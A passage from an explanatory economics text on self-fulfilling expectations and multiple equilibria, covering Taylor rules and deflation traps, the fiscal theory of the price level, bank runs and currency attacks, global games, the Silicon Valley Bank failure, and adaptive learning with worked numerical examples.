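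Any rule that satisfies the Taylor principle at the target and has a floor produces a second steady state. As inflation falls below the target, the central bank cuts the interest rate by more than inflation falls, so the rate drops below the level that savers require. That required level keeps falling with inflation, but the actual rate stops at the floor, so the two must become equal again at a lower inflation rate.

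The economy can also end up in deflation if it starts near the target. Suppose that prices are fully flexible and the real return is always 2%, so that expected inflation equals the interest rate minus 2. If inflation is 1.9% this year, the rule sets the interest rate at 3.85%, and people must expect inflation of 1.85% next year. The gap from the target then grows by half each year. Inflation falls to 1.24% after five years and to −0.56% after eight, and it reaches −2% in the tenth year and stays there. People's forecasts are right throughout, so this path is an equilibrium, and a different starting point would give a different one. The linear model discards these paths because they leave the neighbourhood of the target, but the floor on the interest rate keeps them from exploding.

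Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohe and Uribe found the same problem in a model with sticky prices in *The Perils of Taylor Rules* (1998, journal version 2001). Even when the target is locally the only equilibrium, infinitely many equilibrium paths typically start arbitrarily close to it and end up somewhere else. Some lead to the steady state where policy is weak, and others to a permanent cycle around the target. They concluded that judging policy only near the target could lead to bad advice. In the 2000s, some economists saw Japan's near-zero interest rates and falling prices as an example of the deflationary steady state.

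A central bank can try to rule out these paths by committing to abandon its normal rule if the economy drifts too far. If people believe the threat, the drift never starts and the bank never has to carry it out. Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2002), in *Avoiding Liquidity Traps*, looked for fiscal and monetary policies that would rule out such paths while keeping the Taylor rule near the target.

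The floor on interest rates can also leave the model with no equilibrium. It puts a kink in the curve that relates expected to actual inflation, so the curve can cross the diagonal twice, and a bad enough shock may lower it until it does not cross at all. Brouwer's theorem does not guarantee a crossing, because nothing confines inflation to a closed interval. *Coherence without Rationality at the Zero Lower Bound* (Ascari, Mavroeidis and McClung, 2023) finds that the standard model has no rational expectations equilibrium if negative shocks are large or persistent enough. If people look less far ahead, the model can still have a unique equilibrium after such shocks, because expecting continued deflation reduces their spending today by less.

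### Letting the government's budget decide

The fiscal theory of the price level uses taxes and spending, instead of the Taylor principle, to determine the price level. Suppose the government owes 200 dollars and people expect its future budget surpluses to be worth 100 baskets of goods today. The debt equals the value of those surpluses only if a basket costs 2 dollars. If a basket cost 1 dollar, the debt would be worth 200 baskets, twice what the surpluses could repay. Bondholders would feel richer and spend more, which would push prices up until a basket cost 2 dollars.

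This argument determines the price level only if the government does not adjust its surpluses to the value of its debt. If it raises taxes whenever the debt is worth more, its budget balances at any price level, so the argument rules none out. Eric Leeper described the possible combinations of interest-rate rules and tax policies in 1991. There can be a single equilibrium if the interest-rate rule satisfies the Taylor principle and the government always adjusts taxes to cover its debt, or if the rule is weak and the government does not adjust. If the rule is weak and the government does adjust, there are many equilibria.

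Predictions depend heavily on which combination of monetary and fiscal policy applies, since deficits can drive inflation under the fiscal theory. But the combinations are hard to tell apart in the data, because they differ partly in what a government or central bank would do in situations that never arise in equilibrium. Joint estimates of monetary and fiscal policy still suggest that indeterminacy was important before 1979, but one also gives a 37% probability to a regime in which fiscal policy determined inflation.

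Critics of the fiscal theory say it relies on a threat to let the government's budget fail to add up. Cochrane has replied that the Taylor principle is itself a threat to make inflation explode. Okano argues more formally that the fiscal theory adds a condition to the model, so it changes the problem instead of choosing among the solutions to the original one.

### When people forget old signals

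In *Determinacy without the Taylor Principle*, Angeletos and Lian (2023) argue that the other equilibria may be so fragile that policy doesn't need to rule them out. In an indeterminate economy, consumers respond to a meaningless signal only because they expect the next generation to respond to it, and that generation responds only because it expects the same of the one after. This chain never ends, so it requires people in the distant future to know about the signal.

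They suppose instead that knowledge of past events fades, so that only a share (1 − λ)^k of people know about a signal from k periods ago. In a simplified version of their model, let a(k) be the response of spending to a signal from k periods ago. Spending today depends on expected spending tomorrow, multiplied by a number δ that is above 1 when policy breaks the Taylor principle. Only people who know about the signal can expect a response to it, so

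a(k) = δ × (1 − λ)^k × a(k+1).

With perfect memory (λ = 0), a response of any size can start and then fade, as in the one-equation model. But if 1% of people lose track of the signal each period and δ is 1.05, roughly what a coefficient of 0.8 on inflation implies, the share who remember falls below 1/1.05, or about 95%, from the fifth period on. Each response then has to be larger than the last to justify the one before it. By the fiftieth period, it would have to be about 19,000 times the initial response. Since spending cannot grow without limit, the initial response must be zero. The same holds for any λ above zero, however small, and even if the central bank fixes its interest rate, so the only equilibrium left is the one in which the economy responds to fundamentals.

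The conclusion depends on memory fading completely. If 96% of people remembered the signal forever, sunspot equilibria could still exist when δ is 1.05. People may also not need to remember the signal, because they can see past output and inflation, which partly reflect it. Angeletos and Lian show that the result can still hold if people see these outcomes imperfectly, or if they see them perfectly but immediately forget a small part of the fundamentals. They leave open whether people could coordinate on something else they observe, such as public debt. They also consider only equilibria near the steady state, so the deflation trap remains possible.

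Under their result, the Taylor principle would no longer be needed to choose the equilibrium, but a strong response to inflation could still dampen swings within it, for example when people overreact to noisy public news. Fiscal policy could not choose the equilibrium either. Bassetto (2024), in lecture slides on the paper, observes that the Taylor principle and the fiscal theory both rest on what people expect in the far future, and asks whether anyone would understand or believe a policy that reaches so far ahead.

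Angeletos and Lian do not claim to have settled the problem, noting that markets may help people coordinate and so bring back the other equilibria. They also suggest that a self-fulfilling boom may be harder to sustain than a bank run. A boom needs an endless series of generations to respond to the same signal, whereas a run only needs depositors to expect one another to withdraw now.

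## When do bank runs and currency crises fulfil themselves?

A bank promises to return deposits on demand but lends most of the money for years. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's 1983 model explains both why people want this arrangement and why it can collapse. Diamond (2007) works through the model with simple numbers in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*.

### A bank with two equilibria

A hundred people have 1 dollar each. An investment of 1 dollar pays 1 dollar if the investor ends it early and 2 dollars if he waits. Of the hundred, 25 will need their money early and the other 75 will be able to wait, but nobody yet knows which group he will be in.

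A bank collects the 100 dollars, invests them, and offers each depositor 1.28 dollars for withdrawing early or about 1.81 for withdrawing late. If only the 25 who need cash withdraw early, the bank cashes in 32 dollars of its investments to pay them. The remaining 68 dollars grow to 136, which gives the other 75 depositors about 1.81 each.

People who dislike risk prefer the deposit to investing alone. If consuming c gives satisfaction of 1 − 1/c, for example, average satisfaction is 0.391 with the deposit and 0.375 when investing alone, even though the deposit lowers the average payment from 1.75 to 1.68. The deposit works as insurance against needing money early. An ordinary insurer could not sell this insurance, because it could not check who really needs the money.

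The bank can't check either, so people who could wait may withdraw too. If a share f of depositors withdraws early, the bank has 1 − 1.28f left per original dollar. This doubles, and the share 1 − f who waited divide it, so each of them gets

2(1 − 1.28f)/(1 − f).

If a fraction f of depositors withdraw early, those who wait each get (2 − 2.56f)/(1 − f). Waiting is better as long as this is more than the 1.28 paid for withdrawing early, which is true when f is below 0.72/1.28, or 56.25%. If half the depositors withdraw, those who wait get 1.44. If 60% withdraw, they get 1.16 and would have done better to run. If 79 or more of the 100 depositors try to withdraw, the bank cannot pay them all, since 79 × 1.28 is 101.12 and it has only 100, and nothing is left for anyone who waits.

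The reaction map is therefore a step function. If depositors expect fewer than 56.25% to withdraw, only the 25% who need cash do so, and if they expect more, everyone does. Predictions of 25% and 100% both confirm themselves. At exactly 56.25%, depositors who could wait are indifferent between waiting and withdrawing, so that prediction could also confirm itself. But even the smallest change in expectations would lead away from it, as at the 40% point in the running example.

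For a run to start, the share of depositors expected to withdraw must jump from 25% to more than 56.25%. Diamond concludes that the trigger must be something nearly everyone sees and believes the others see. A newspaper story that the bank is in trouble could start a run even if many readers know it is false, because they expect others to act on it. A sunspot could also start one if everyone believed it would. Diamond also recommends that banks have large lobbies, since passers-by who see a queue in the street may conclude that a run has begun.

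### Why deposit insurance can work without paying out

The bank could announce that it will stop paying after 25 early withdrawals. Anyone who waits would then get 1.81 however many others tried to withdraw, so nobody would have a reason to run and the bank would never have to carry out the threat. This works only if the bank knows how many people need cash. If the number is sometimes 35, stopping at 25 leaves ten people without money they need. Depositors must also believe that the bank will stop when it said it would.

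Deposit insurance avoids these problems. The government promises every depositor 1.28 early or 1.81 late, whatever other depositors do. Waiting is then always better for those who can wait, so only 25 people withdraw early and the bank can pay everyone itself. The insurance removes the run equilibrium and never pays out in the model.

Deposit insurance prevents runs only if people believe that the government could pay. If all 100 depositors withdrew, they would be owed 128 dollars and the bank would have only 100. A government can raise the other 28 dollars through taxes, but a private insurer would have to keep large reserves, tying up money that banks exist to invest. A central bank can also prevent a run by lending to the bank, but it may decide not to. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the depth of the Great Depression in the United States partly on the Federal Reserve's failure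 to lend.

Insurance becomes costly when banks can choose their investments, which the bank in the model cannot do. Suppose a bank has 100 dollars of insured deposits. It can make a safe loan that returns 102, or a gamble that returns 130 or 60 with equal chances. The gamble returns only 95 on average, but the owners gain an average of 15 from it and only 2 from the safe loan, because the insurer covers the loss of 40 when the gamble fails. Insured depositors have no reason to object. Without insurance, they would demand higher interest or take their money elsewhere.

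Governments therefore supervise insured banks, and most limit how much they insure. The US limit is normally 250,000 dollars per depositor at each bank, so anyone with more than that at one bank still has a reason to run.

### Attacks on a currency

A government that fixes its exchange rate similarly promises to exchange its currency for foreign money at a set price. Chamley (2012) compares a fixed rate to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch the stag only if they act together. Speculators' combined funds are much larger than the central bank's reserves, so an attack will succeed if enough of them join.

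Maurice Obstfeld formalized this in 1996, and an example with two speculators shows how it works. Each has 6 billion pesos to exchange for dollars at one peso per dollar, and attacking costs each 1 billion pesos. If the central bank runs out of dollars, the peso falls to 1.5 per dollar.

- With reserves of 20 billion dollars, the central bank can survive even if both speculators attack. Each would lose the 1 billion, so neither attacks.
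- With reserves of 6 billion, one speculator can exhaust them alone and gain 3 − 1 = 2 billion. If both attack, they get 3 billion dollars each and gain 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 billion. Attacking is better whatever the other does, so the peg falls.
- With reserves of 10 billion, a lone attacker leaves the central bank with 4 billion and loses 1 billion. If both attack, they get 5 billion dollars each and gain 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 billion. Either both attack or neither does, and both outcomes are equilibria.

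Only the middle level of reserves allows a self-fulfilling crisis. In practice, governments often abandon a fixed exchange rate well before reserves run out, because defending it is painful. If investors expect the currency to fall, they demand higher interest rates, which are painful when unemployment is already high. Obstfeld (1995), in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, argues that this pain determines whether several equilibria exist. The middle range then consists of economic conditions in which the government would keep the peg if people trusted it and abandon it if they did not. His earlier paper, *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises*, argued that even a peg that could last forever may break down in this way.

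Krugman (1996), in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, accepts that such crises can happen if a country's position is not certain to get worse, but thinks that well-financed speculators make them less likely. In the example, a single speculator with all 12 billion pesos would attack reserves of 10 billion without waiting for anyone else, so there is only one equilibrium. Krugman also finds the evidence for self-fulfilling crises in the 1990s weaker than some researchers had claimed. A crisis that looks unnecessary afterwards may have followed from doubts about the peg that were reasonable at the time, and it is very hard to tell such a crisis from a self-fulfilling one.

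### What if people know slightly different things?

In these examples the exact reserves are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on without end. In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that a model with several equilibria may have only one if each person instead has a slightly different estimate. They called such situations global games. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the idea to currency crises in 1998, and their *Global Games* (2000) surveys other uses.

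The simplest case has many speculators and a currency peg of strength θ, which falls if the share of speculators attacking is greater than θ. Attacking costs c, between 0 and 1, and pays 1 if the peg falls. If θ is below 0, the peg falls even if nobody attacks, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everyone attacks. If θ is between 0 and 1 and everyone knows it exactly, there are two equilibria.

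Now suppose that each speculator's only information about the peg's strength, θ, is his own estimate, which has a small random error. Each attacks if his estimate is below a common cutoff. The weaker the peg, the more speculators have estimates below the cutoff, so there is a critical strength θ* below which the peg falls. At that strength, the share attacking equals θ*.

Consider a speculator whose estimate is right at the cutoff. He has no idea whether his estimate is high or low compared with other people's, so he thinks that the share with lower estimates is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Those people are the attackers. The peg falls if their share is above θ*, which he thinks has probability 1 − θ*. His expected gain from attacking is therefore 1 − θ* − c. Since he is at the cutoff, he must be indifferent, so this gain is zero and

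θ* = 1 − c.

If attacking costs 0.4, every peg weaker than 0.6 falls and every stronger one survives.

The speculators need not agree on a cutoff, because reasoning from the extremes leads them to it. Suppose the cost is 0.4 and the errors are equally likely to be anything between −0.1 and 0.1. Someone with an estimate below 0.02 thinks there is more than a 40% chance that θ is below zero, so he attacks even if he expects nobody else to. Enough people do this to bring down any peg weaker than 0.1. Knowing that, anyone with an estimate below 0.12 attacks, which brings down any peg weaker than about 0.18, and so on. Likewise, nobody with an estimate above 1.02 attacks, so pegs stronger than about 0.93 must survive, which discourages people with slightly lower estimates. Both sequences of peg strengths converge to 0.6.

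This works however small the errors are, as long as they are not zero. Expectations still matter, because a peg with a strength of 0.5 would survive if nobody attacked it, yet it always falls. But the fundamentals now determine whether a peg falls, and a coin toss or a sunspot no longer has any effect. A government can also predict a policy's effect. For example, raising the cost of an attack from 0.4 to 0.7 lowers the critical strength from 0.6 to 0.3.

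In 2005 Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner applied the same method to the Diamond–Dybvig bank and found that depositors run when the quality of the bank's investments falls below a single threshold. The threshold is higher if the bank promises more to those who withdraw early, so better insurance against needing cash early makes a run more likely.

### How public news brings back several equilibria

The single threshold depends on people relying mostly on private information. Suppose they also see a public estimate of θ, such as an official statistic. Let v be the typical error of the private estimates and w the typical error of the public one, both measured as standard deviations of bell-shaped errors. Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices*, give the condition for the equilibrium always to be unique, which is

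v ≤ 2.5 × w²,

where 2.5 is the rounded square root of 2π. If the public estimate has a typical error of 0.2, private estimates must have an error no larger than 0.1. If the public error falls to 0.1, the private error must be no larger than 0.025. Otherwise there are several equilibria for some values of the public estimate. Christian Hellwig reached a similar conclusion in 2002. A public estimate is useful for guessing what other people will do, because they have all seen it. A private one mainly helps its owner guess θ.

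Angeletos and Werning argue that better private information can lead to several equilibria rather than one, because people who trade on it reveal it through prices. In their basic model, the error in the market price is proportional to the square of the private error. Halving the private error cuts the price's error to a quarter, which lowers the largest private error that guarantees a single equilibrium to a sixteenth of its previous value. Several equilibria therefore always exist when the errors are small enough. They get the same result if people see what others are doing instead of a price, for example by watching a queue outside a bank.

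Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2004), in *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change*, find that several equilibria can also return if speculators can attack more than once. When a peg survives an attack, everyone learns that it is not very weak, and nobody attacks again immediately unless new information arrives. As people gather more private information, they give less weight to the peg's survival, and another attack becomes possible but not certain. The strength of the peg may then determine whether it eventually falls, but not when or after how many attacks. A crisis could therefore follow a calm period even if nothing about the country had changed.

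### Telling a panic from an insolvency

A run can cause the failure of a bank that could have paid everyone, but if the bank has already lost its depositors' money, the run only changes who bears the loss and how soon. Liberty Street Economics (2024), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes three checks for whether a run caused a failure. Large amounts of deposits must have left before the bank closed. The bank's assets should have been worth enough afterwards to repay most of what it owed. The failure should also have been hard to predict, since attentive depositors would not have kept money for long in a bank that was visibly failing.

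In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) find that simple figures in published accounts, such as falling solvency and growing use of expensive funding, predicted American bank failures well between 1863 and 2024, including failures with runs. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026), they used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. Runs were much more common at weak banks, but strong banks had them too, especially after bad news about the economy or other banks. Strong banks usually survived by demonstrating their strength, getting help from other banks or temporarily suspending withdrawals.

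This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which any healthy bank can fail because of a sunspot. It fits the global-games account better, in which runs depend on fundamentals. Expectations may still have mattered at weak banks. A bank just below Goldstein and Pauzner's threshold would fail predictably, but it would have survived if its depositors had stayed. Runs could also endanger strong banks, some of which survived only by refusing to pay depositors for a while.

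### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender with about 209 billion dollars in assets, failed in March 2023 after a run that lasted less than two days. Its customers were mainly technology companies and their investors. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost much of their market value, but accounting rules allowed the bank to keep most of them on its books at their original cost. About 94% of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, compared with an average of 41% at other large banks.

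On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank's parent company announced that it had sold 21 billion dollars of securities at a loss of 1.8 billion and planned to raise 2.25 billion by selling shares. The Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that customers asked to withdraw about 42 billion dollars the next day, almost a quarter of all deposits. On 10 March they asked for another 100 billion. Together these requests came to about 85% of deposits, and regulators closed the bank that morning.

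On the first check, deposits clearly left before the failure. The second fits a pure panic less well. The inspector general reports that the failure was expected to cost the deposit insurance fund 16.1 billion dollars, although the bank had reported 15.5 billion of capital to absorb losses. Some of that cost may have come from having to sell the bank's assets quickly. The evidence on the third check is mixed. At the start of March, 23 of the 24 stock analysts who covered the company recommended buying or holding its shares, and its credit ratings had not changed for years. But investors had been increasing their bets against it since April 2022, and the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* reports that the bank had failed its own tests of whether it could survive large withdrawals.

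The bank is also hard to classify as simply solvent or insolvent, because its solvency depended partly on what its depositors did. Suppose a bank has $92 of deposits and $8 of capital, all invested in six-year bonds that cost $100 and pay 2% a year. If market rates rise to 4.5%, the bonds will sell for only about $87. If the depositors leave, the bank has to sell the bonds and cannot repay them in full. If they stay and accept 1% interest, the bank covers its costs every year and gets back the full $100 at the end. The loss on the bonds is real, but as long as depositors accept 1%, it leads to failure only if they expect each other to leave. If they began to demand the market rate, the bank would slowly become insolvent even without a run.

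The Fed's review found that social media and the close ties between Silicon Valley Bank's customers appear to have fuelled the run. Diamond had suggested that a bank is safer if its depositors have no common source of information, and this bank's depositors had several. CBS News' *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs* notes that the run took hours, whereas runs in 2008 took days. A run this fast leaves a central bank much less time to lend, or to find out whether the bank is worth saving. Lending by others may not be enough either. First Republic, another Californian bank, lost more than 100 billion dollars of deposits that spring, even though 11 large banks had deposited 30 billion dollars with it to restore confidence.

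*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) found that during the run on Silicon Valley Bank, shares of banks already widely discussed on Twitter lost 4.3 percentage points more of their value than those of other banks. An early draft reported a difference of 6.6 points for the most discussed third of banks. Deposit outflows that quarter were also larger at banks that combined heavy Twitter exposure with familiar weaknesses.

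A bank's shares tended to fall after several hours of heavy attention on Twitter, especially if users shared the messages widely. The tone of the messages made little difference, and negative messages did not add to the risk of a run. This is consistent with Twitter working as a public signal. People who see a message spreading learn that others have seen it too, and may withdraw their money for that reason even if they doubt the message. However, the hourly evidence comes from share prices, and shareholders may have sold because they expected a run, even if no depositor had read the messages.

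## Which equilibrium do people reach by learning from data?

Silicon Valley Bank's depositors had hours to decide and no record of similar days to learn from. People who forecast prices or inflation usually have years of data and can revise their forecasts as more arrives. How they learn matters because the definition of a rational expectations equilibrium doesn't explain how people arrive at correct forecasts.

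Understanding the economy is not enough to make rational expectations the best forecast, because the best forecast also depends on what other people expect. In the farmers' market from the first section, the price averages 9 minus half the price that farmers expect, so the rational expectation is 6. But if everyone else expects 8, the price will average 5, and a farmer who understands the market perfectly should forecast 5. Evans and McGough (2020), in *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics*, conclude that it is not generally rational to have rational expectations unless everyone else has them.

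Economists who study adaptive learning assume that people forecast roughly as economists do. In their models, people choose a forecasting rule, estimate it from past data, act on its forecasts, and re-estimate it when new data arrive.

### From a forecasting rule to the outcomes it causes

Suppose the farmers believe that the price varies around a fixed average c because of the weather. Economists call such a belief the perceived law of motion. The farmers don't know c, so they use the average of past prices and plant accordingly. The price then averages 9 − 0.5c, which is the actual law of motion. The function that takes the perceived law to the actual one is the T-map, here

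T(c) = 9 − 0.5c.

Its fixed point is 6, the only belief that turns out to be correct.

Leaving the weather aside, suppose the price was 8 in the first year. The farmers expect 8 again in the second year, but the price is 5, so the average falls to 6.5. They expect 6.5 in the third year, the price is 5.75, and the average falls to 6.25. After five years the average is 6.11. The farmers get close to the rational expectation without knowing how their own planting affects the price.

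Farmers can also use other information, such as the cost of fuel in spring. Suppose each extra dollar of fuel cost raises the autumn price by 3 dollars if expectations stay the same, because farmers plant less. Their rule is now that the price equals c plus b times the amount by which fuel costs more than usual. If they believe that b is 1, an extra dollar of fuel cost makes them expect a price one dollar higher. They therefore plant a little more than they otherwise would, which lowers the price by 50 cents, so the actual effect of the extra dollar is 2.5 dollars. The T-map takes c to 9 − 0.5c and b to 3 − 0.5b, and its fixed point is c = 6 and b = 2.

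To estimate c and b, the farmers can use least squares, the standard statistical method, which chooses the coefficients that make the sum of squared forecast errors as small as possible. A version called recursive least squares updates the old estimates without going back to the old data. Let B(t) be the list of estimates after t years, and let z(t) be the list (1, extra fuel cost). Then

B(t) = B(t−1) + (1/t) × R(t)⁻¹ × z(t) × error(t),

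where error(t) is the actual price minus the forecast from last year's estimates. The matrix R(t) averages the products of the entries of z over all years so far, and dividing by it adjusts the correction for how much fuel costs usually vary. The factor 1/t makes each correction smaller as the data accumulate.

### The equation that learning follows

Each time the farmers revise their estimates, they change the price behavior they are trying to learn. Marcet and Sargent (1989), in *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models*, note that such people act on a "continually falsified assumption" that the law of motion never changes. To find out where this process leads, Marcet and Sargent used a method that the engineer Lennart Ljung had developed for control systems.

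After many years, the average revision is about (T(B) − B)/t. Since the revisions are small, it takes many of them to change beliefs noticeably, and the random shocks in those years largely cancel out. Beliefs then come to follow a smooth path given by

change in beliefs = T(beliefs) − beliefs.

The change is per unit of "notional time", in which year t counts for only 1/t of a unit. Marcet and Sargent proved that least-squares learning can settle only at a fixed point of the T-map, which is a rational expectations equilibrium. Whether it can settle at a particular equilibrium depends on whether this equation returns beliefs to that equilibrium after a small disturbance. Equilibria that meet this condition are called expectationally stable (E-stable). George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja made the condition a standard tool, especially through their 2001 book *Learning and Expectations in Macroeconomics*.

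If people estimate a single number, the condition for learning to settle on an equilibrium is that the slope of the T-map there is below 1. If the slope is 0.7 and their estimate is one point too high, the outcome is only 0.7 points too high, so the estimate falls. With a slope of 1.3, the outcome would be 1.3 points too high and the estimate would rise further.

If people estimate several numbers, a matrix of derivatives replaces the slope, and all its eigenvalues must have real parts below 1. A real eigenvalue is the factor by which the T-map multiplies an error with particular proportions, such as an error in c twice as large as the error in b. Complex eigenvalues correspond to errors that also rotate from one part to another. Only the real part of a complex eigenvalue matters, because beliefs move in small steps.

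In any market where the price is a constant plus a coefficient *a* times the expected price, the T-map has slope *a*, so people learn the equilibrium if *a* is below 1 but not if it is above 1. Margaret Bray and Eugene Savin proved in 1986 that estimates converge with probability 1 when *a* is below 1, and Marcet and Sargent's method shows that they converge with probability 0 when *a* is above 1. In ordinary markets like the farmers', *a* is negative because a high expected price increases supply, which lowers the actual price.

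Suppose depositors at the bank in the running example believe that the share withdrawing varies around a fixed average, which they estimate from daily counts. The T-map is then the reaction map g, with slopes of 0.76 at 10%, 1.15 at 40% and 0.60 at 90%. The equilibria at 10% and 90% pass the test and the one at 40% fails. Estimates below 40% tend to move toward 10%, and estimates above 40% tend to move toward 90%. Learning therefore rules out the equilibrium at 40%. Which of the other two people reach depends on where their estimates begin and on chance events in the early data, because early observations move an average most.

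Evans and Honkapohja, in their dictionary entry *Learning in Macroeconomics*, say that learning usually leaves far fewer equilibria, though not always just one. When several remain, a run of unusual shocks can push people's estimates away from one of them. Proofs that people are certain to reach a particular equilibrium therefore usually assume that people ignore data that would move their estimates outside some range.

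The test is easier to pass than requiring forecasts to converge when they are repeatedly corrected as in the first section, where each new forecast equalled the last outcome. The radio station's forecasts of traffic on two roads swung forever between 80% and 20% because its reaction map has a slope of −1. If the station instead forecasts the average of all past shares, it forecasts 50% on the third day and is right from then on.

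### Reaching an equilibrium by reasoning alone

In 1992 Roger Guesnerie asked when people could work out an equilibrium without data, which he called "eductive" learning. It requires everyone to know how the market works and that everyone else is rational, to know that everyone else knows this, and so on without end.

The farmers can do this. Nobody expects a price below 0, so the price cannot average more than 9. Since everyone knows that, nobody expects more than 9, so the price cannot average less than 4.5. The same reasoning then rules out an average above 6.75, and after that one below 5.625. Each step halves the remaining range until only 6 is left.

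Now suppose that farmers respond more strongly, so the price is 18 minus twice the expected price, but never below 0. The equilibrium is still 6. If everyone expected 0, the price would be 18, and if everyone expected 18, it would be 0, so farmers cannot rule out any price between 0 and 18 by reasoning. Even if they knew that everyone expected a price between 5 and 7, they could conclude only that the price would be between 4 and 8.

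The farmers can still learn the equilibrium from data, because a slope of −2 is below 1. If the price is 7 in the first year and they expect the average of past prices, the price is 4 in the second year and 7 in the third. The average is then exactly 6, and it stays there unless the weather moves the price.

Eductive stability requires a to be between −1 and 1, whereas E-stability requires only that a be below 1. Convergence by reasoning alone is therefore the stricter condition, but it is the relevant one for people who must act at once in a new situation. In the bank example, reasoning from the extremes shows only that withdrawals will be between 10% and 90%, so depositors who know the formula and know that the others are rational still can't tell which equilibrium will occur.

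### Which inflation rate can people learn?

It is clearer which equilibrium people reach by learning when a government pays its bills by printing money. Suppose a government needs goods worth 10 each year, and people hold money worth 100 − 40x, where x is the factor by which they expect prices to rise in a year. If they expect 25% inflation (x = 1.25), they hold 50 and lose a fifth of it to inflation, which is 10. If they expect 100% inflation (x = 2), they hold 20 and lose half of it, which is also 10. Either rate of inflation pays for the spending, so both are equilibria.

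The money people hold each year consists of last year's money, reduced by inflation, plus the 10 just printed. This gives the T-map

T(x) = (100 − 40x)/(90 − 40x).

Its slope is 0.25 at 25% inflation and 4 at 100%, so people can learn only the lower rate. If they expect 90% inflation, they see 71% and lower their forecast. If they expect 110%, they see 167% and inflation keeps rising. These numbers are invented, but Evans and Honkapohja report the same result for the standard model. The lower rate also responds to policy as one would expect, falling to 21% when the spending is cut to 9. The same cut would raise the higher rate to 106%.

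James Bullard and Kaushik Mitra applied the test to interest-rate rules in 2002. For a rule that responds to current inflation and output, they found that people can learn the equilibrium under exactly the condition that makes the New Keynesian model determinate, k(fp − 1) + (1 − d)fx > 0. It helps to explain this result that the eigenvalues of the T-map are the inverses of the roots found in the third section. With a coefficient of 0.8 on inflation, the roots are 1.55 and 0.89, so the eigenvalues are about 0.65 and 1.12. If people overestimate average inflation and output in the proportions that belong to the larger eigenvalue, both turn out 12% further above normal than expected, and people raise their estimates. With a coefficient of 1.5, the eigenvalues are complex with size 0.79, so their real parts are below 1 and errors die out.

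This suggests another explanation for the high US inflation of the 1970s. If the Federal Reserve's response was too weak, as Clarida and colleagues estimated, there may have been no equilibrium that people could learn. Evans and Honkapohja think the result would presumably have been general instability, even without sunspots.

The test also suggests that holding the interest rate fixed can drive the economy away from equilibrium. Around 2014 some economists, including Cochrane, argued that a central bank could raise inflation to its target by raising the interest rate to the level consistent with that target and keeping it there. With rational expectations, inflation would seem bound to follow. But if people expect 1% inflation and the interest rate rises to 4%, borrowing becomes expensive in real terms. They spend less, inflation turns out lower than they expected, and their forecasts fall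 further. With the third section's numbers, a fixed rate gives an eigenvalue of about 1.7. Evans and McGough (2018) simulated raising the interest rate from zero to 2% for five periods and then returning it to zero. The economy moved away from the equilibrium even though people's initial beliefs were only slightly wrong.

A model can have only one bounded equilibrium that people still cannot learn. Bullard and Mitra found that this happens when the interest rate responds to last quarter's data, with a coefficient on inflation above 1 and a moderately strong response to output. If the interest rate instead responds to forecasts, and very strongly to forecast output, people can learn the usual equilibrium even though others exist, some of them driven by sunspots.

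Learning also gives a reason to doubt that people would reach the deflationary steady state that results from the floor on interest rates. The third section's example with flexible prices has an inflation target of 2% and a second steady state at −2%. Suppose people expect −1.9%. The interest rate must then be 0.1% to give savers their real return of 2%, and the rule sets that rate only if inflation is −0.6%. People see higher inflation than they expected and revise their forecasts upwards, away from the deflationary steady state.

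The floor can still do harm when prices are sticky. Evans, Guse and Honkapohja found in 2008 that if people become pessimistic enough, the economy can enter a spiral in which inflation and output keep falling while the interest rate stays at zero. In their model, people can learn the target only if their expectations start close enough to it, but fiscal policy can help the economy escape the spiral.

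Ascari and colleagues studied a model in which demand keeps switching between a good state and a bad one. The model has up to four rational expectations equilibria, in which the interest rate is at its floor in neither state, only the bad state, only the good state, or both. At most one is learnable, and if one is, its interest rate is above the floor in the good state.

If no rational expectations equilibrium exists, people who try to learn how inflation depends on the state of demand can easily drive the economy into a deflationary spiral. But if they ignore demand and forecast only the long-run averages of inflation and output, they can often still learn stable forecasts. When there are forecasts that match the averages they produce, exactly one set of them is learnable.

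### Does the central bank need a threat?

The Taylor principle leaves one bounded equilibrium and many explosive ones. In the third section's flexible-price example, the gap between inflation and its target can grow by half each year while everyone forecasts correctly.

Cochrane (2011) objects that nothing in the model pushes inflation onto the bounded path, because supply equals demand and households optimize on every path. On his reading, the central bank achieves its target only by threatening to make inflation explode if people expect anything else.

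Bennett McCallum had already argued, in a 2009 exchange with Cochrane, that people could not learn the explosive paths. Turned around, the example's equation makes this year's gap equal to the gap expected next year divided by 1.5, plus any shock to policy. Suppose people believe that the gap is multiplied by b each year, so that they expect next year's gap to be b times this year's. Then

gap = (b/1.5) × gap + shock, and therefore gap = shock/(1 − b/1.5).

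Last year's gap does not appear in the result. If people believe that b is 1.4, the gap is 15 times the shock, but it does not tend to grow from one year to the next, so anyone who estimates b from the data will revise it towards zero. An explosive path is possible only if b is exactly 1.5, when the equation allows a gap of any size.

Cochrane replied in 2009 and 2011 that this depends on people seeing the shocks to policy. These shocks may persist for years without anyone outside the central bank observing them, and people then have to forecast from past inflation alone. He argued that in that case people can learn the explosive path.

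Evans and McGough found that he was right in one case, when people forecast from exactly two past values of inflation, the fewest that can describe the explosive path. That path is then E-stable, but it is not if people use three or more. With three, errors in one direction die out but errors in the other grow. The ordinary equilibrium is E-stable for any number of past values, as long as outcomes do not respond more than one for one to expectations.

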